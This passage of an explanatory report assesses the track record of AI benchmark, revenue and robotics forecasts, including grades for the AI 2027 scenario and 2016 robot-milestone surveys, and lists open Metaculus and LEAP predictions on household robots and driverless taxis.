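| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |

The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath come from OpenAI's o3, which came out around the time of the survey, so some respondents probably based their forecasts on the older, lower scores.

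Epoch AI considers these forecasts mostly good, and they were mostly good when measured in percentage points. But the rates of progress they implied were too high or too low by up to a factor of about two, even though the forecasts looked only one year ahead. Errors of that size would put the 90% date for the dishes anywhere from 11 to 45 months away. That is close to the example's range of 15 to 44 months, but robot forecasts usually have to look further ahead and rely on fewer trials.

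Many forecasters who explained their Cybench predictions said only that the benchmark was hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. For SWE-bench Verified, forecasters argued that developers would train hard for the test and that scores rise steeply in the middle of their range. Epoch AI finds both arguments sound and can't fully explain why the score fell short.

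The fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, scores machine-learning research relative to a human baseline, much as Drone-Bench does for drone programs. The best score rose from 0.61 to 1.13, very close to the median forecast of 1.1. This shows that people can forecast a baseline score without converting it to log-odds. But some forecasters predicted more than 1.82, the highest possible average by Epoch AI's calculation. Working out the maximum score before extending a trend would help avoid such forecasts.

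The same people did worse at predicting the use of AI outside tests. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their current rate of income extended over a full year) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion.

Other groups' forecasts have been both too low and too high. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) underestimated progress on three older tests: MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. In spring 2026, the institute's LEAP survey asked participants to predict the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts'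 median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In early May, before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the medians forecast for the end of December.

People who expected very rapid progress have tended to overshoot instead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that in the scenario's first year, progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. The size of the error depended heavily on the measure. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, which was about a sixth of the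 predicted gain in log-odds. METR's 80% time horizon, by contrast, grew at almost exactly the rate of a central version of the AI Futures Project's model.

### The record of robot forecasts

Forecasts about robots are fewer and usually much vaguer, but some from 2016 have now come due. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the answers of machine-learning researchers who were asked in 2016 how likely robots were to reach certain milestones within one, five and ten years. Rivière and Denain's assessment from February 2026 makes it possible to grade two of them:

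| Milestone | Median chance within 5 years | Median chance within 10 years | State in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | 50% | 90% | Early research |
| Fold laundry | 50% | 80% | Reliable in the laboratory with simple items |

The furniture forecast was much too early. In the best demonstration, a person still drove all the screws. Only 25 researchers answered the furniture question, and their ten-year probabilities ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 70%. The median of 90% made the group look far more confident than it was.

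The laundry forecast is harder to grade because the result depends on how the milestone is defined. Robots can fold towels and T-shirts with few failures, so a generous judge would count the forecast as correct. If the milestone is folding mixed laundry as fast as a person, robots had not reached it in February, when they typically took three to ten times as long.

Another forecast from 2016 was vaguer and has held up better. Stone, Brooks and colleagues predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* that research on robot arms would become applicable in the home "perhaps around 2025". By early 2026, Physical Intelligence's robot could tidy bedrooms it had never seen, though it often needed more than one try. That fits a forecast about research fairly well, but families still couldn't buy a robot that tidied dependably.

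Recent forecasts have more often predicted success too late. Robots completed most of Holson's household challenges within about three months, though Holson had expected the challenges to last up to 18. The earlier forecasts may look worse partly because they set a higher standard for success. A robot can succeed once on video years before it can do the task reliably, so the same robots can be ahead of one forecast and behind another. This difference doesn't explain the furniture forecast's error, since no robot had completed even one full assembly on its own.

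Anthropic's forecast for the drone can't be graded on timing, because it named the last obstacle correctly but gave no date for overcoming it.

Investment in humanoid robots has been no easier to predict than their abilities. State of AI Report's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews its prediction that this investment would trail off, when it instead doubled from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. The mistake was to assume that investors would wait for evidence that customers wanted the robots. According to the report, it is still unclear whether the robots will succeed commercially, and rising investment isn't itself evidence that they work.

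The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-author of the 2016 study on life in 2030, published a long list of dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them every year since. By 2026, he had graded every prediction dated before 2030, and 19 with later dates remained. He has added five ten-year predictions, including some on humanoid robots and self-driving cars, and plans to report on them every year until 2037. Setting dates in advance makes it much harder to reinterpret a forecast once the outcome is known.

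### Forecasts still open

Many current predictions about robots come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) asks about a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy, and lists estimates for related questions. For driverless taxis, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes LEAP's forecasts. These are the main dates, with the published ranges in brackets:

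| Forecast | Source and date | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| A machine builds with LEGO as well as a kindergartner | Metaculus, late 2025 | March 2027 (April 2025 to January 2030) |
| A reliable, general household robot exists | Metaculus, late 2025 | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) |
| A robot on sale can safely change a nappy | Metaculus, late 2025 | July 2041 |
| A robot that learns new tasks from video costs under $20,000 | Metaculus, 2026 | 74% chance before 2030 |
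| Driverless cars provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips | LEAP experts, 2025 | End of 2030 |
| Factories produce a million new robots a month | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | End of 2028 |

The predicted dates for some robot tasks, such as assembling LEGO, have drawn closer only slowly. In 2016, the median researcher gave robots a 60% chance of assembling LEGO within ten years. Nine years later, forecasters still expected robots to be more than a year away from doing it even as well as a kindergartner.

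The nappy estimate comes from only 18 forecasters and probably reflects more than robots' skill, since a robot may be able to change a doll's nappy long before a company is willing to sell it for use on babies. The estimates can also change quickly. The forecast chance of a cheap robot that learns from video was 45% in the late-2025 snapshot and later rose to 74% on Metaculus. Users cite falling Chinese prices as one reason, and many robots already cost less than $20,000, so part of the rise reflects lower prices rather than better learning.

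LEAP's median expert expected driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips to grow from 0.27% in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030, which requires it to double about once a year for six years. METR's trend for Tesla's driving system is slower, but the two are compatible because LEAP's forecast is of use, which depends on permits and the number of cars as well as on how well they drive.

The forecast of a million robots a month in *AI 2027* is the boldest of these forecasts and the most conditional. In the ending that contains it, AI systems far beyond human ability arrive by the end of 2027, design better robots and direct the conversion of existing factories. The forecast therefore doesn't extend any trend in what robots can do, and the first-year grades don't test it. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its planned speed, that production rate would be reached around the end of 2030.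 *AI 2027* also said at the outset that its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 rested largely on extending trends and that later ones were much less certain.

Even if robots become capable of a task when forecast, production could delay their wide use, because a company can copy a new model to every existing robot at once but has to build each additional robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) assumes robots can do most manual work and examines how quickly manufacturers could build the factories and obtain the parts.
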